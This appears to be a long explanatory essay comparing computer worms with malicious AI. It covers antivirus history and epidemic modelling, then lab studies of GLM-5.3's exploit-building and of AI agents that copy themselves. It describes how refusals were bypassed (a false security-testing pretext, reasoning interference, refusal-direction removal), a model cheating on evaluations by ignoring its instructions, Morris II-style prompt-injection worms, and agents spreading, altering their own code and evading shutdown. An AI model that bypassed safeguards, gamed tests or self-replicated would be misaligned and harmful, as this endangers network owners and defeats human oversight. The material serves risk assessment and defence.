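The first antivirus programs searched files for fragments of code from known viruses. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, shows how easily this fails. If a virus marks infected files with the number 1234567, a scanner can look for that number, but the virus writer only has to shorten it to 123456. Cohen also described a virus that puts random, meaningless statements between its own instructions, so that each copy looks different. Scanners of this kind need a sample of every virus, so somebody has to catch it first. That was manageable in 1988, when about one new virus appeared each month. By 2003, Spafford put the rate at more than ten a day.

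Antivirus makers therefore began to check what programs do as well as what they look like. This can catch a virus nobody has seen before, but harmful programs mostly use the same functions as useful ones. For example, backup software and ransomware both rewrite thousands of files. Cohen suggested raising an alarm whenever a program performed a normally rare action too often, but noted that a virus could stay just below the threshold if its author knew what it was. NotPetya posed a similar problem when it spread using administrators' real passwords, because administrators routinely log in to other people's machines.

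The next problem was responding to viruses quickly enough. *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart et al., 1995) describes two IBM systems. One was a neural network that learned to tell infected programs from clean ones, and IBM built it into its commercial antivirus product. The other was a prototype "immune system" that identified a new virus, analysed it automatically and removed every copy it could find. IBM later aimed to send out a cure within minutes of the first detection. That would have been fast enough for most viruses, but even five minutes would have been too late for most of Slammer's victims. Somayaji (2007), in *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis*, concluded that biological metaphors had been more useful for describing malicious software than for building better defences.

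Automatic updates fix the flaw a worm uses, so it no longer matters what the worm looks like. They work well where people install them, but many companies put them off for fear of breaking other software, and hospitals with old equipment may have no update to install. Updates also require users to trust their suppliers. NotPetya's makers exploited that trust by spreading it from a legitimate software company's servers.

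Defenders can also take down the servers or domains that a malicious program depends on. Registering WannaCry's domain had much the same effect as a takedown, though the worm's design made this unusually easy. Slammer depended on no outside server, so there was nothing to take down. Other malicious programs keep changing domains, or pass commands directly between infected machines.

Prosecution has been the weakest of these defences, at least in the early record. Spafford counted fewer than a dozen convictions for malicious software by 2003, despite tens of thousands of viruses and worms. The Philippines could not prosecute ILOVEYOU's author, whose virus spread around the world by email in 2000, because it had no law against what he did. Nobody had identified Slammer's author when Moore and colleagues published their study. Intelligence officers, such as those behind NotPetya, have little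 to fear from foreign courts as long as they stay in their own country.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Cohen also proved that no program can recognise every virus without error. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. Given any program, D correctly answers whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs.
2. Write a program C that contains D and runs D on C itself.
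3. If D answers that C is a virus, C stops without infecting anything. C is then not a virus, so D was wrong.
4. If D answers that C is not a virus, C infects another program, so D was wrong again.

D gives a wrong answer about C in either case, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same result through the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it in every case. If someone attaches an infection to the end of a harmless program, the combination infects something only if the original program finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem. The same reasoning rules out a perfect test for almost any interesting behaviour. The unsolvable cases that Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list include detecting code that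 waits for a trigger before it acts. An AI system is a program too, so no test can establish for every possible system whether it would ever do harm.

This result matters less in practice than it seems to. It means every detector is wrong about some program, but that program may be one that nobody will ever write. A detector can still be right nearly all the time, and its makers can choose which kind of mistake it makes more often. A detector that flags every program misses no viruses, and one that flags nothing raises no false alarms, but both are useless. Commercial products miss some viruses because customers will not put up with constant false alarms.

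Defenders can also protect a computer without deciding whether a program is malicious. Evans gives the example of running a suspicious program on a temporary copy of the user's files and then deleting the copy. Cohen thought that complete isolation was the only provably safe policy, but it would end all sharing between users.

Cohen also pointed out a simpler problem that causes defenders more trouble in practice. Any particular virus can be caught by some detector, but an attacker who knows which detector a victim uses can write a virus that gets past it. Attackers can buy antivirus programs and test their viruses against them before releasing them.

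### When an outbreak dies out

Defenders do not have to catch every copy of a worm to stop it. They only have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, as a simple model borrowed from the study of diseases shows:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − dI

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the total number of machines that the worm can infect, and dI/dt is the rate at which I changes. The spreading rate b is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per hour if all the others were still healthy. As the infection spreads, more of its attempts hit machines that already have it, which is why the model multiplies bI by the healthy share, 1 − I/N. The last term is the number of machines that defenders clean per hour, at a removal rate d. (The d in dI/dt is only the usual notation for a change.)

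At the start almost every machine is healthy, so the number of infected machines grows at a rate of about b − d. If d is larger than b, the outbreak dies out. If b is larger, it grows until new infections and removals balance, which happens when b(1 − I/N) = d. The infected share is then 1 − d/b.

If b is 2 per hour and d is 0.5 per hour, the outbreak at first doubles about every 28 minutes, then levels off with 1 − 0.5/2 = 75% of the machines infected. Cleaning twice as fast lowers this to 50%, and the worm disappears only once d reaches 2. Patching machines beforehand can also stop the worm. If 80% of them are immune, each infected machine infects at most 0.4 others per hour, which is less than the removal rate of 0.5, so the outbreak dies out even though a fifth of the machines are still vulnerable.

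The model also implies that, because Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, defenders would have had to clean the average infected machine within about 12 seconds to stop it. They would have had 53 minutes for Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in 2001 and doubled every 37 minutes. People can do a lot in 53 minutes, but only an automatic system or a patch installed beforehand could have stopped Slammer.

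Kephart and White, among the first to analyse computer viruses in this way, assumed that every machine has equal contact with every other. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* describes the evidence that real networks are different as overwhelming. Some machines and people have far more connections than others, which helps a worm that reaches them but also lets defenders start with them. When Cohen measured file sharing in 1984, he found that a few users accounted for most of it and concluded that protecting them would slow a virus greatly. The model also assumes that a machine can catch the worm again right after being cleaned. That is realistic if nobody has fixed the flaw, as Purdue found in 1988, but too pessimistic if cleaning includes a patch.

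### Does the comparison hold for AI?

The best argument for the comparison is that computer worms have kept causing losses but have never caused a catastrophe. Tom Johansmeyer, who used to run a company that estimates insured losses from disasters, found 21 cyber attacks since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million and affected many organisations. Together they cost about $310 billion in 2023 prices, and 93% of the losses occurred between 1998 and 2008. NotPetya cost less than the average for these attacks.

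These figures are rough because Johansmeyer took many of them from news sites and company blogs, which rarely explained their methods. He also left out attacks on single companies, so part of the apparent decline may only mean that criminals moved from worms to extorting one victim at a time. Even if the true total were ten times higher, it would be about 3% of one year's world output, spread over 25 years. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is a fall in world output of more than half. A malicious AI that did only what worms have done would do far less damage than that.

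However, defenders deserve only part of the credit for this record. Slammer stopped spreading because it had run out of machines to infect, and WannaCry stopped because it had a built-in kill switch. The attackers' motives also limited the damage. Morris and Slammer's author did not try to destroy anything, and WannaCry was built to collect ransoms. NotPetya's makers did want to cause destruction, but mainly in one country. The argument for alarm is about the few people who would want to do as much harm as possible, and the history of worms provides very little evidence about them.

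Shared defences also support the comparison, since antivirus updates protect even people who know nothing about security. Lohn also counts such defences in defenders' favour. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants to extend them to a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and react to departures from it. Banks already use such models to spot fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri wants public support for small utilities, schools and local governments that could not build such defences themselves, and accepts that the race between attackers and defenders will never end. This approach seems right for common attacks, but a shared defence works less well against attacks unlike those it was built to stop.

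A worm is fixed code, while an AI agent can change its approach. A team at MIT translated Morris's worm back into readable instructions within 36 hours of its release, and from then on anyone could know what every copy would do. Slammer's traffic was recognisable because every copy sent the same thing, and WannaCry's copies all looked for the same domain. Even Cohen's virus with random statements changed only its appearance, not its behaviour. If one way into a network is closed, an agent can look for another, and researchers cannot tell what it will try by reading its weights.

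Morris's 1988 worm could run on only two types of computer, and Spafford credits the variety of operating systems with keeping it to at most a tenth of the internet. An agent that can write its own exploits could also get around this protection, because it would not be limited to systems its maker had prepared for.

Defenders would have some advantages they lacked against worms. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, they can download the same model and study how it attacks before anyone releases the agent. They can also run a captured copy thousands of times in isolation to learn how it tends to behave, even if nobody can predict each step. And a capable model is much harder to hide than the Slammer worm, which took up 376 bytes, because it needs hundreds of gigabytes and powerful hardware. These requirements should make an AI that copies itself spread more slowly than a worm, at least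 for now. They help less against an agent that attacks from one rented machine, since it does not need to spread.

The comparison is weakest for harm outside computers. Maersk could wipe its machines and reinstall their software because the hardware was undamaged. Cohen compared his virus to a disease that infects everyone without symptoms, then kills them all at the same moment. He expected the disease to wipe out most of modern society, and the equivalent computer virus to stop most computer use for a significant time. Human bodies have no similarly quick fix, so if an AI helped someone make such a pathogen, past recoveries from computer worms would give little reason to expect another recovery.

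The lessons that apply to AI are mostly about preparation. Defenders still have to remove copies faster than they spread, and neither a worm nor an AI can use a flaw that has already been fixed. Organisations also need a way to communicate when their network is down. In 1988 the people fighting the worm depended on the network it was clogging. In 2017 the NHS had a national plan that it had never tested locally, and staff coordinated through WhatsApp on their own phones. Relying on catching a sample, finding its weakness and sending everyone a fix would be much riskier with an AI agent, because it may have changed its approach by the time the fix arrives.

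## Laboratory tests of models whose safeguards were removed

An agent can write its own exploits only if the model behind it has the skill and the model's safeguards don't stop it. Researchers can test both conditions without attacking anyone, and several groups did so with GLM-5.3 in September and October 2026.

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, opened the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 to customers on 14 August 2026. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to allow for safety testing. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

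GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from further training, according to Z.ai's model card, which noze reproduces. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had grown faster than it expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, so some improvement was to be expected. If a developer can more than double a model's skill at building exploits without training a new base model, somebody who downloads the weights might be able to add skills as well as remove refusals. However, few people who would want to do this have Z.ai's expertise or computing power.

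### Turning known flaws into attacks

The main test in Anthropic's study of 29 September was ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. V8 constantly runs code from strangers, so a flaw in it can let a malicious page do things no web page should be able to do.

An attacker usually builds an exploit for such a flaw in stages. At first they may only be able to crash the program, then read parts of its memory, then change them, and finally run any code they choose. ExploitBench records how far a model gets. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes why the last stages worried Anthropic most. The company's closed model Claude Mythos Preview could turn flaws into partial exploits and also combine these into a complete attack, which earlier models could hardly do.

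In the fullest account of the results, the Russian trade press article *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия*, Antipov (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.2, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, and the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all scored close to zero.

Anthropic also ran its own harder test on software from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that automatically searches open-source programs for flaws. To succeed, a model had to take full control of which instructions a program ran next. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of runs and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all 100 tasks.

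Z.ai had published results of its own in August, and the table puts them next to Anthropic's.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 | About 0 | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| OSS-Fuzz programs, full control | Anthropic | 4% | 0% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench, average score | Z.ai | 54.4% | 24.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5 or Fable 5) |
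| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | Z.ai | 130 of 869 | 39 of 869 | 293 of 869 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| CyberGym, flaws found | Z.ai | 84.5% | 77.2% | 83.8% (Mythos 5 or Fable 5) |

It is unclear which Anthropic model Z.ai used for comparison. Baptista and Chen say it was Mythos 5, which lacks cybersecurity safeguards, but the model card labels the same column Fable 5, the version that has them. If it was Fable 5, the safeguards may have lowered its scores.

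The difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be due to chance. If both models had a true success rate of about 13% and every attempt were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time. So on this test GLM-5.3 was roughly as good as a model that Anthropic had announced five months earlier and had considered too dangerous for general release. The best closed models of August were well ahead of GLM-5.3 on both of Z.ai's tests of exploit building.

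ExploitBench gives a model credit for every stage of an attack it reaches, so GLM-5.3's average of 54.4% does not mean that it completed more than half of the attacks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured a score of 32% for Kimi K3, a model that almost never produced a complete exploit in Anthropic's test. The number of complete exploits is a better measure of danger, because an attacker can't do much with a partial one.

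The overall success rate does not show how much an attacker would gain by retrying a failed task. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so 410 attempts presumably means ten at each. If GLM-5.3 had a 12% chance on every task, ten tries would give it a 73% chance of solving any given task at least once. But it would also score 50 out of 410 if it solved five tasks every time and the other 36 never, and then retrying would not help. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

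Known flaws make a test easier because somebody else has already found them and the model may have seen descriptions of them during training. Tests that use known flaws are still useful, because attackers do much of their damage with known flaws that people have not patched. But neither of Anthropic's exploit tests shows whether GLM-5.3 can attack software with no known flaws.

### Two sessions with a researcher

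Anthropic also ran a much less formal test, in which a researcher gave GLM-5.3 a copy of a popular browser on a Linux machine and set it to look for weaknesses. Antipov reports that within a day the model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the part of the browser that runs web programs and combined them into a working attack. Opening the resulting web page would have exposed every file on the user's computer that the browser could be made to read. Anthropic told the browser's developer and has not named the browser. In the same series of tests, GLM-5.3 found possible flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and networking software, which Anthropic was still checking.

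In the other session, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash the details of two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. In eight hours the model linked them into a reliable attack on computers with ARM processors, the type in most phones and recent Macs. This required defeating a hardware protection meant to stop attackers from redirecting a program. The researcher spent about 20 minutes on the attack, and the model's work would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

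These sessions are the most alarming part of the study and also the least controlled. The study reports two successes but not how many similar sessions failed, so they don't give a success rate. They also don't measure how much the model helped, because the same researcher wasn't given the same job without it. An Anthropic security researcher can tell a promising lead from a dead end, and might have steered the model in ways that a beginner could not. The second session took only 20 minutes of human attention, so there can't have been much steering, but choosing which two flaws to combine may have been the hard part.

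Still, a single success proves that something is possible. Nobody had reported this browser flaw, so partial memorisation can't explain the success. Before these sessions, one could argue that open-weight models did well only on old flaws they had partly memorised.

### How often the refusals failed

A skilled model is only useful to a criminal if it cooperates. GLM-5.3 does have refusal training, and when Anthropic's testers told it outright to attack a remote system, it refused every time. The 64% to 100% range that Fasano and colleagues give for bypassing its safeguards covers several techniques, which Antipov separates:

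| What the testers did | How often GLM-5.3 started on the harmful task |
|---|---|
| Asked directly | 0% |
| Falsely described the job as legal security testing | 64% |
| Interfered with the model's reasoning | 92% |
| Altered the weights by an already public method | 100% |

These rates measure how often a model cooperates, and a model that cooperates can still fail at the attack. But a user can ask again after a refusal. If each request had an independent 64% chance of cooperation, the model would cooperate at least once in three requests 95% of the time.

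Better training can't fully stop the false story about legal testing from working. Companies pay security professionals to break into their systems, and these professionals ask for the same help as criminals do. A model receives only text, so it can't check whether the user really has permission.

None of the techniques worked against safeguarded Claude models in Anthropic's tests. This comparison warrants some caution because Anthropic built one of the two products, chose the attacks, and had ample opportunity to strengthen Claude against attacks it already knew about. But outsiders can't alter Claude's weights because they don't have them, so that difference between the products has little to do with training.

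Altering GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of processor time, which Anthropic valued at roughly $4,400, nearly four times Vonk's estimate of $1,200. The job would take less than a day on 100 rented processors. Only one person has to pay for it, because the altered weights are a file that everybody else can copy. The number of people who could have such a model therefore depends much less on the price of removing the safeguards than on whether anyone who has done it shares the result.

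SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses AI risks, found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the harmful tasks it was given. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. Both findings can be right because jailbreak tests measure how well a model resists attempts to trick it, and they reveal little about tasks it would never have refused. NIST was also comparing GLM-5.2 with other weakly guarded models. Refusal rates depend heavily on what testers ask for, and GLM-5.3's ranged from 0% to 100%, so a single figure for a model's safety can be misleading.

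### Why trained refusals are shallow

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that a model's refusal is separable from what it knows about law, danger and other people. If refusal were spread throughout the model and tangled up with that knowledge, removing refusal would wreck the model.

While a language model processes text, its internal state at each step is a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a pattern across that list, with some numbers going up together and others going down. Researchers have found directions that correspond to fairly abstract things, such as whether a text is in French or has a positive tone. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that largely controlled refusal.

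Suppressing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests they had previously refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. The second result is important because suppressing almost anything inside a model might disrupt its refusals by accident. A direction that also produces refusals when strengthened is much more likely to be the actual mechanism behind them.

A plausible explanation is the order in which models learn. A model gets nearly all its knowledge from vast amounts of text. Refusal training comes much later and uses far less data. The simplest change that produces refusals is for the model to recognise a certain type of request and politely decline. This leaves the knowledge in place, since the training never rewards the model for forgetting anything. Removing the safeguards then only requires disabling the refusals.

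This also explains why removing safeguards reduces ability so little. Arditi and colleagues found almost no change on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The altered models did somewhat worse only on a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, possibly because some of its questions come close to topics that models tend to refuse. Anthropic got a similar result with GLM-5.3, a model ten times larger than any of these, which lost hardly any of its general or hacking ability when altered. The hacking result is not surprising. Writing an exploit takes the same understanding of memory, processors and program logic as fixing a difficult bug, so there is no separate dangerous skill that could be damaged along with the refusals.

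The 2024 result reflects how developers trained their models at the time, and nothing proves that refusals have to be this simple. A developer could try to spread refusals more widely through the model, or train the model to resist being changed. But an attacker with the weights can go beyond suppressing a direction and retrain the model for as long as their money lasts. Because of that possibility, OpenAI retrained its own open-weight model in a worst-case study before releasing it.

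### What other testers found

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. It also benefits if people believe Mythos Preview was as special as Anthropic claimed. These interests are a good reason to look for testers who don't share them, but not a reason to think the numbers are wrong.

CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's. It found that GLM-5.3 had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model, which is consistent with Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek. CAISI also found it to be about four months behind the leading American models across its tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates the gap in hacking at six to seven months. A lag of this size fits well with Anthropic's finding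 that GLM-5.3 roughly matched a model announced in the spring.

CAISI's and Anthropic's results also agree for the previous generation of models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2's hacking abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and both models scored about zero in Anthropic's exploit tests.

CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, and only selected users can get the most powerful of them. The lag it reports therefore measures a difference in capability. An ordinary criminal has to choose between a closed model that refuses or reports him and an open-weight model that does neither, so GLM-5.3 may be the best hacking model available to him. CAISI has no commercial interest in the results, but it is part of the American government, which is not neutral about Chinese AI.

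A second government has tested the model. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai claims the same. Epoch AI, a research group that sells no models, also got GLM-5.3 to build working browser attacks, in its case on Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the computing cost at about $1,000. A Chinese developer, an American competitor, two governments and an independent group have all found roughly the same thing, so Anthropic's commercial interests are unlikely to explain the result.

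### Attacks with several stages, and nobody watching

After using an exploit to break in, an intruder usually still has to find passwords, move to other machines and locate whatever is worth stealing. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once and never completed the other ten. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

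Even successful results can overstate a model's skill, because the model may have reached the right answer by a method the testers meant to forbid. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes separate evaluations by Irregular in which the model violated its instructions. To prevent cheating in its own tests, Z.ai restricted internet access and removed the history of code changes. Cheating may mean that a malicious AI would be less capable than its scores suggest, but an agent that ignores its limits when they are in the way is also harder to test, and harder for the person who released it to control.

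The biggest difference between Anthropic's exploit tests and a real attack is that the tests had no security team to notice strange behaviour, disconnect a machine or change the passwords partway through. How much this matters depends on the kind of work. An attacker can build an exploit on a private copy of the target software, as the models did in the laboratory. Nobody else sees the failed attempts that crash the browser, and they don't make the next attempt less likely to work. A success rate of 12% is therefore enough, and the laboratory figure should carry over to the real world fairly well.

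Inside someone else's network, an attacker may not get a second attempt, because every failed login or crashed program may raise an alarm. Counting an agent as successful if it succeeds at least once in several tries is therefore a generous standard for this sort of work. An agent that gets through a simulated network once in ten tries might be caught nine times out of ten in a well-guarded company, but might never be noticed in a small one where nobody reads the logs.

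## Laboratory tests of AI programs that copy themselves

An agent that attacks from one machine stops when somebody switches that machine off. If it could copy itself to other machines, it would survive, and this ability would make a released AI most like a computer virus. To spread without help, an agent has to get through five stages:

- obtain the weights
- obtain a computer powerful enough to run them
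- pay for that computer, unless it steals one
- start a working copy there, including the software that lets the model use tools
- stay in place when somebody tries to remove it

To copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer. An agent built on an open-weight model can skip this stage because whoever releases it has already downloaded the weights.

### The first claims

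In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. Two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of attempts respectively. A critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, found gaps in the statistics and noted that the copies went only to a separate filesystem. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later Fudan test in which a smaller model succeeded 70% of the time, again with direct access to the target. Copying files and starting a program is routine system administration, so these tests covered little more than the fourth stage.

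The "Morris II" worm of 2024, named after the 1988 worm, was a piece of text that made an AI email assistant misbehave and pass the same text on to other assistants. Elgan reports in *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* that a team from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit tried it on ChatGPT, Gemini and an open model. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports 2,250 trials of a similar attack on OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, with five different models, some of which blocked part of the attack. These attacks don't copy the model's weights. The AI is the victim, as The Hacker News (2026) notes, and the people who run the assistants can repair them.

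METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, published an analysis of "rogue replication" in 2024. METR treated agents that acquire their own resources and evade shutdown as a separate kind of threat. Air and colleagues quote a price of $1 to $2 an hour to rent one data-centre processor. A copy renting one full-time would have to earn roughly $700 to $1,400 a month, presumably through fraud, and find a company willing to rent to it.

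The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) turned the stages into 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, deploying them on a computer, and persisting there. On 15 of the 20 families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, according to Air and colleagues. This measure is generous, since a 7% chance on each try is enough to reach it. RepliBench also scored each task separately, but an agent must complete every stage to copy itself. An agent with a 50% chance at each of five stages gets through all five about 3% of the time.

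The institute later reported that measured replication ability had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that no model had spontaneously tried to replicate. The lack of spontaneous attempts is reassuring about accidents, but a malicious person can tell an agent to replicate.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at the American nonprofit Palisade Research combined the stages in one test. They gave an agent the address of a server with a vulnerable website and told it to break in and install a working copy of a model. Closed models can't copy their own weights, so the Claude models copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 122 billion parameters. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused.

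| Share of runs that got this far | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% | 64% | 58% |
| Weights copied | 22% | 86% | 97% | 19% | 56% |
| Model server started | 11% | 70% | 94% | 19% | 33% |
| Copy answers requests | 6% | 16% | 81% | 19% | 33% |

Opus 4 broke in every time but usually failed to copy the weights. Six months later, Opus 4.5 copied them but could rarely get the copy to work. Opus 4.6 usually completed every step. Many of the remaining failures happened because transfers timed out or agents ran out of room for their own notes, so better software around the model might raise the success rate without a better model.

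Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs. Excluding those runs would overstate how often a model succeeds in ordinary use, but it is the right choice for this scenario, where someone has already removed the refusals. The newer Qwen3.6-27B, less than a quarter of the size, did at least as well. However, each model had fewer than 50 runs after excluding refusals, and the two used different agent software, so the smaller model's lead could be luck.

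To spread like a virus, an AI program must also produce copies that can copy themselves. When Air and colleagues started new runs from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B, 9% of second-generation runs and 6% of third-generation runs produced another working copy. In a separate demonstration, nobody intervened after giving Qwen3.6-27B its first instruction. It copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time.

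However, the researchers had arranged for each machine to have the address of the next. They had also put the login details where a successful intruder would find them, which few real websites do. An agent on the open internet would have to search for vulnerable servers with suitable processors. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle, and they didn't test it.

### A worm in an imitation company

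In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made the agent search for ways to spread. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Windows and Linux servers, workstations and household-type devices. They planted at least one weakness in every machine, either a known software flaw or a mistake such as a bad configuration. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others. It ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single processor with 80 GB of memory.

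In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. Individual attacks often failed, but a copy could move on to another machine, and a different copy could attack the difficult one later.

The worm also broke in through three flaws that became public only after its model was trained. It read the published warnings and worked out how to exploit the flaws. WannaCry and NotPetya each carried a fixed set of attacks. Because the Toronto worm can work out new ones, patching one flaw would close only one of its routes.

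The worm's method of getting computing power largely removes the third stage. When the worm captured a machine with a powerful processor, it installed another copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent queries to these stronger ones. The victims pay for the electricity and hardware, so another infection costs the attacker nothing.

The agent altered its own code several times after failing. The researchers had expected that controls inside the agent's machines might fail, so they placed the containment outside them. An agent's ability to change its own code would also be a problem for a malicious releaser, who might want the worm to stay within one country or avoid certain systems. NotPetya spread beyond its makers' main target even though it could not modify itself.

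The experiment deliberately gave every machine a weakness to find, but most real machines don't have one, so the 62% is a poor guide to how much of a real company such a worm would reach. The experiment does show that a fairly small model can find varied weaknesses and keep spreading without instructions.

### Why size matters

Slammer fitted into a network packet of about 400 bytes. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters. If each takes 4 bits, half a byte, the weights fill 160 GB, about 400 million times as much. Moving them over a line of 100 megabits per second takes

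160 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ (100 × 10⁶ bits per second) = 12,800 seconds

or about 3.6 hours. Slammer's whole outbreak was practically over in ten minutes. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, at 4 bits per parameter and without any delays.

| What has to move | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 400 bytes | 0.00003 seconds | Less than a millionth of a second |
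| Model with 9 billion parameters | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Model with 27 billion parameters | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 11 seconds |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 160 GB | 3.6 hours | 2 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 | 377 GB | 8.4 hours | 5 minutes |

The last column weakens the objection about copying time. Machines that can run a large model are usually in data centres, where connections are often far faster than 100 megabits per second. The agent also may not need to send the weights. In some of the Palisade runs, it downloaded them from Hugging Face on its own initiative. Such a download would be hard to distinguish from the site's ordinary traffic, but the site could block the file.

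Hardware is a more serious limit. The weights of GLM-5.3-Flash would fill two of the 80 GB processors that Guan and colleagues used, and running the model would take more memory. Slammer could run on any computer with the right Microsoft software, but only a small share of internet-facing servers have processors suitable for such a model, and their owners tend to notice when an expensive machine slows down.

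### Ways around the size problem

A worm can be small if its model runs somewhere else. The weaker machines in the Toronto experiment worked this way. In 2025 a team at New York University built a ransomware prototype in which a language model ran the attack, from looking through the victim's files to writing a ransom note tailored to their contents. The program called a separate open-weight model instead of containing one. It did not copy itself, so it wasn't a worm, but it showed that a small malicious program can use a large model to make its decisions.

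If every copy relies on a model on the same server, defenders can shut that server down or block the connection, much as registering one domain stopped WannaCry. The Toronto worm avoids this by spreading the model over several captured machines. If one goes offline, the remaining copies send their requests to another.

A self-copying program could instead use a model small enough for ordinary devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this for Anthropic on the kind of hardware found in smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes how the team linked 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The linked boxes could run a model with 26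 billion parameters, but it produced only 0.39 tokens per second.

That is roughly a thousand words an hour. If planning and carrying out one attack took 50,000 tokens, the boxes would need a day and a half. Zhou and Freeman also expect such a worm to take days to double. It would spread slowly but be hard to remove, because hardly anyone checks what a TV box is doing and there is no central machine to switch off.

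No such worm exists yet. Models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to do them all in a row. GLM-5.2 completed a simplified version, reaching all eight emulated devices in four of five trials. Saxton notes that the result is an upper limit because the test left a maintenance port open without a password. GLM-5.2 is much too large to run on a TV box, so the trial tested whether a model has the skill, not whether a model with that skill could fit on the device.

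Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that small models will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The Palisade results for the two Qwen models suggest the same trend. The smallest models still perform very poorly. When Saxton gave a 1-billion-parameter model three household devices to control, it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

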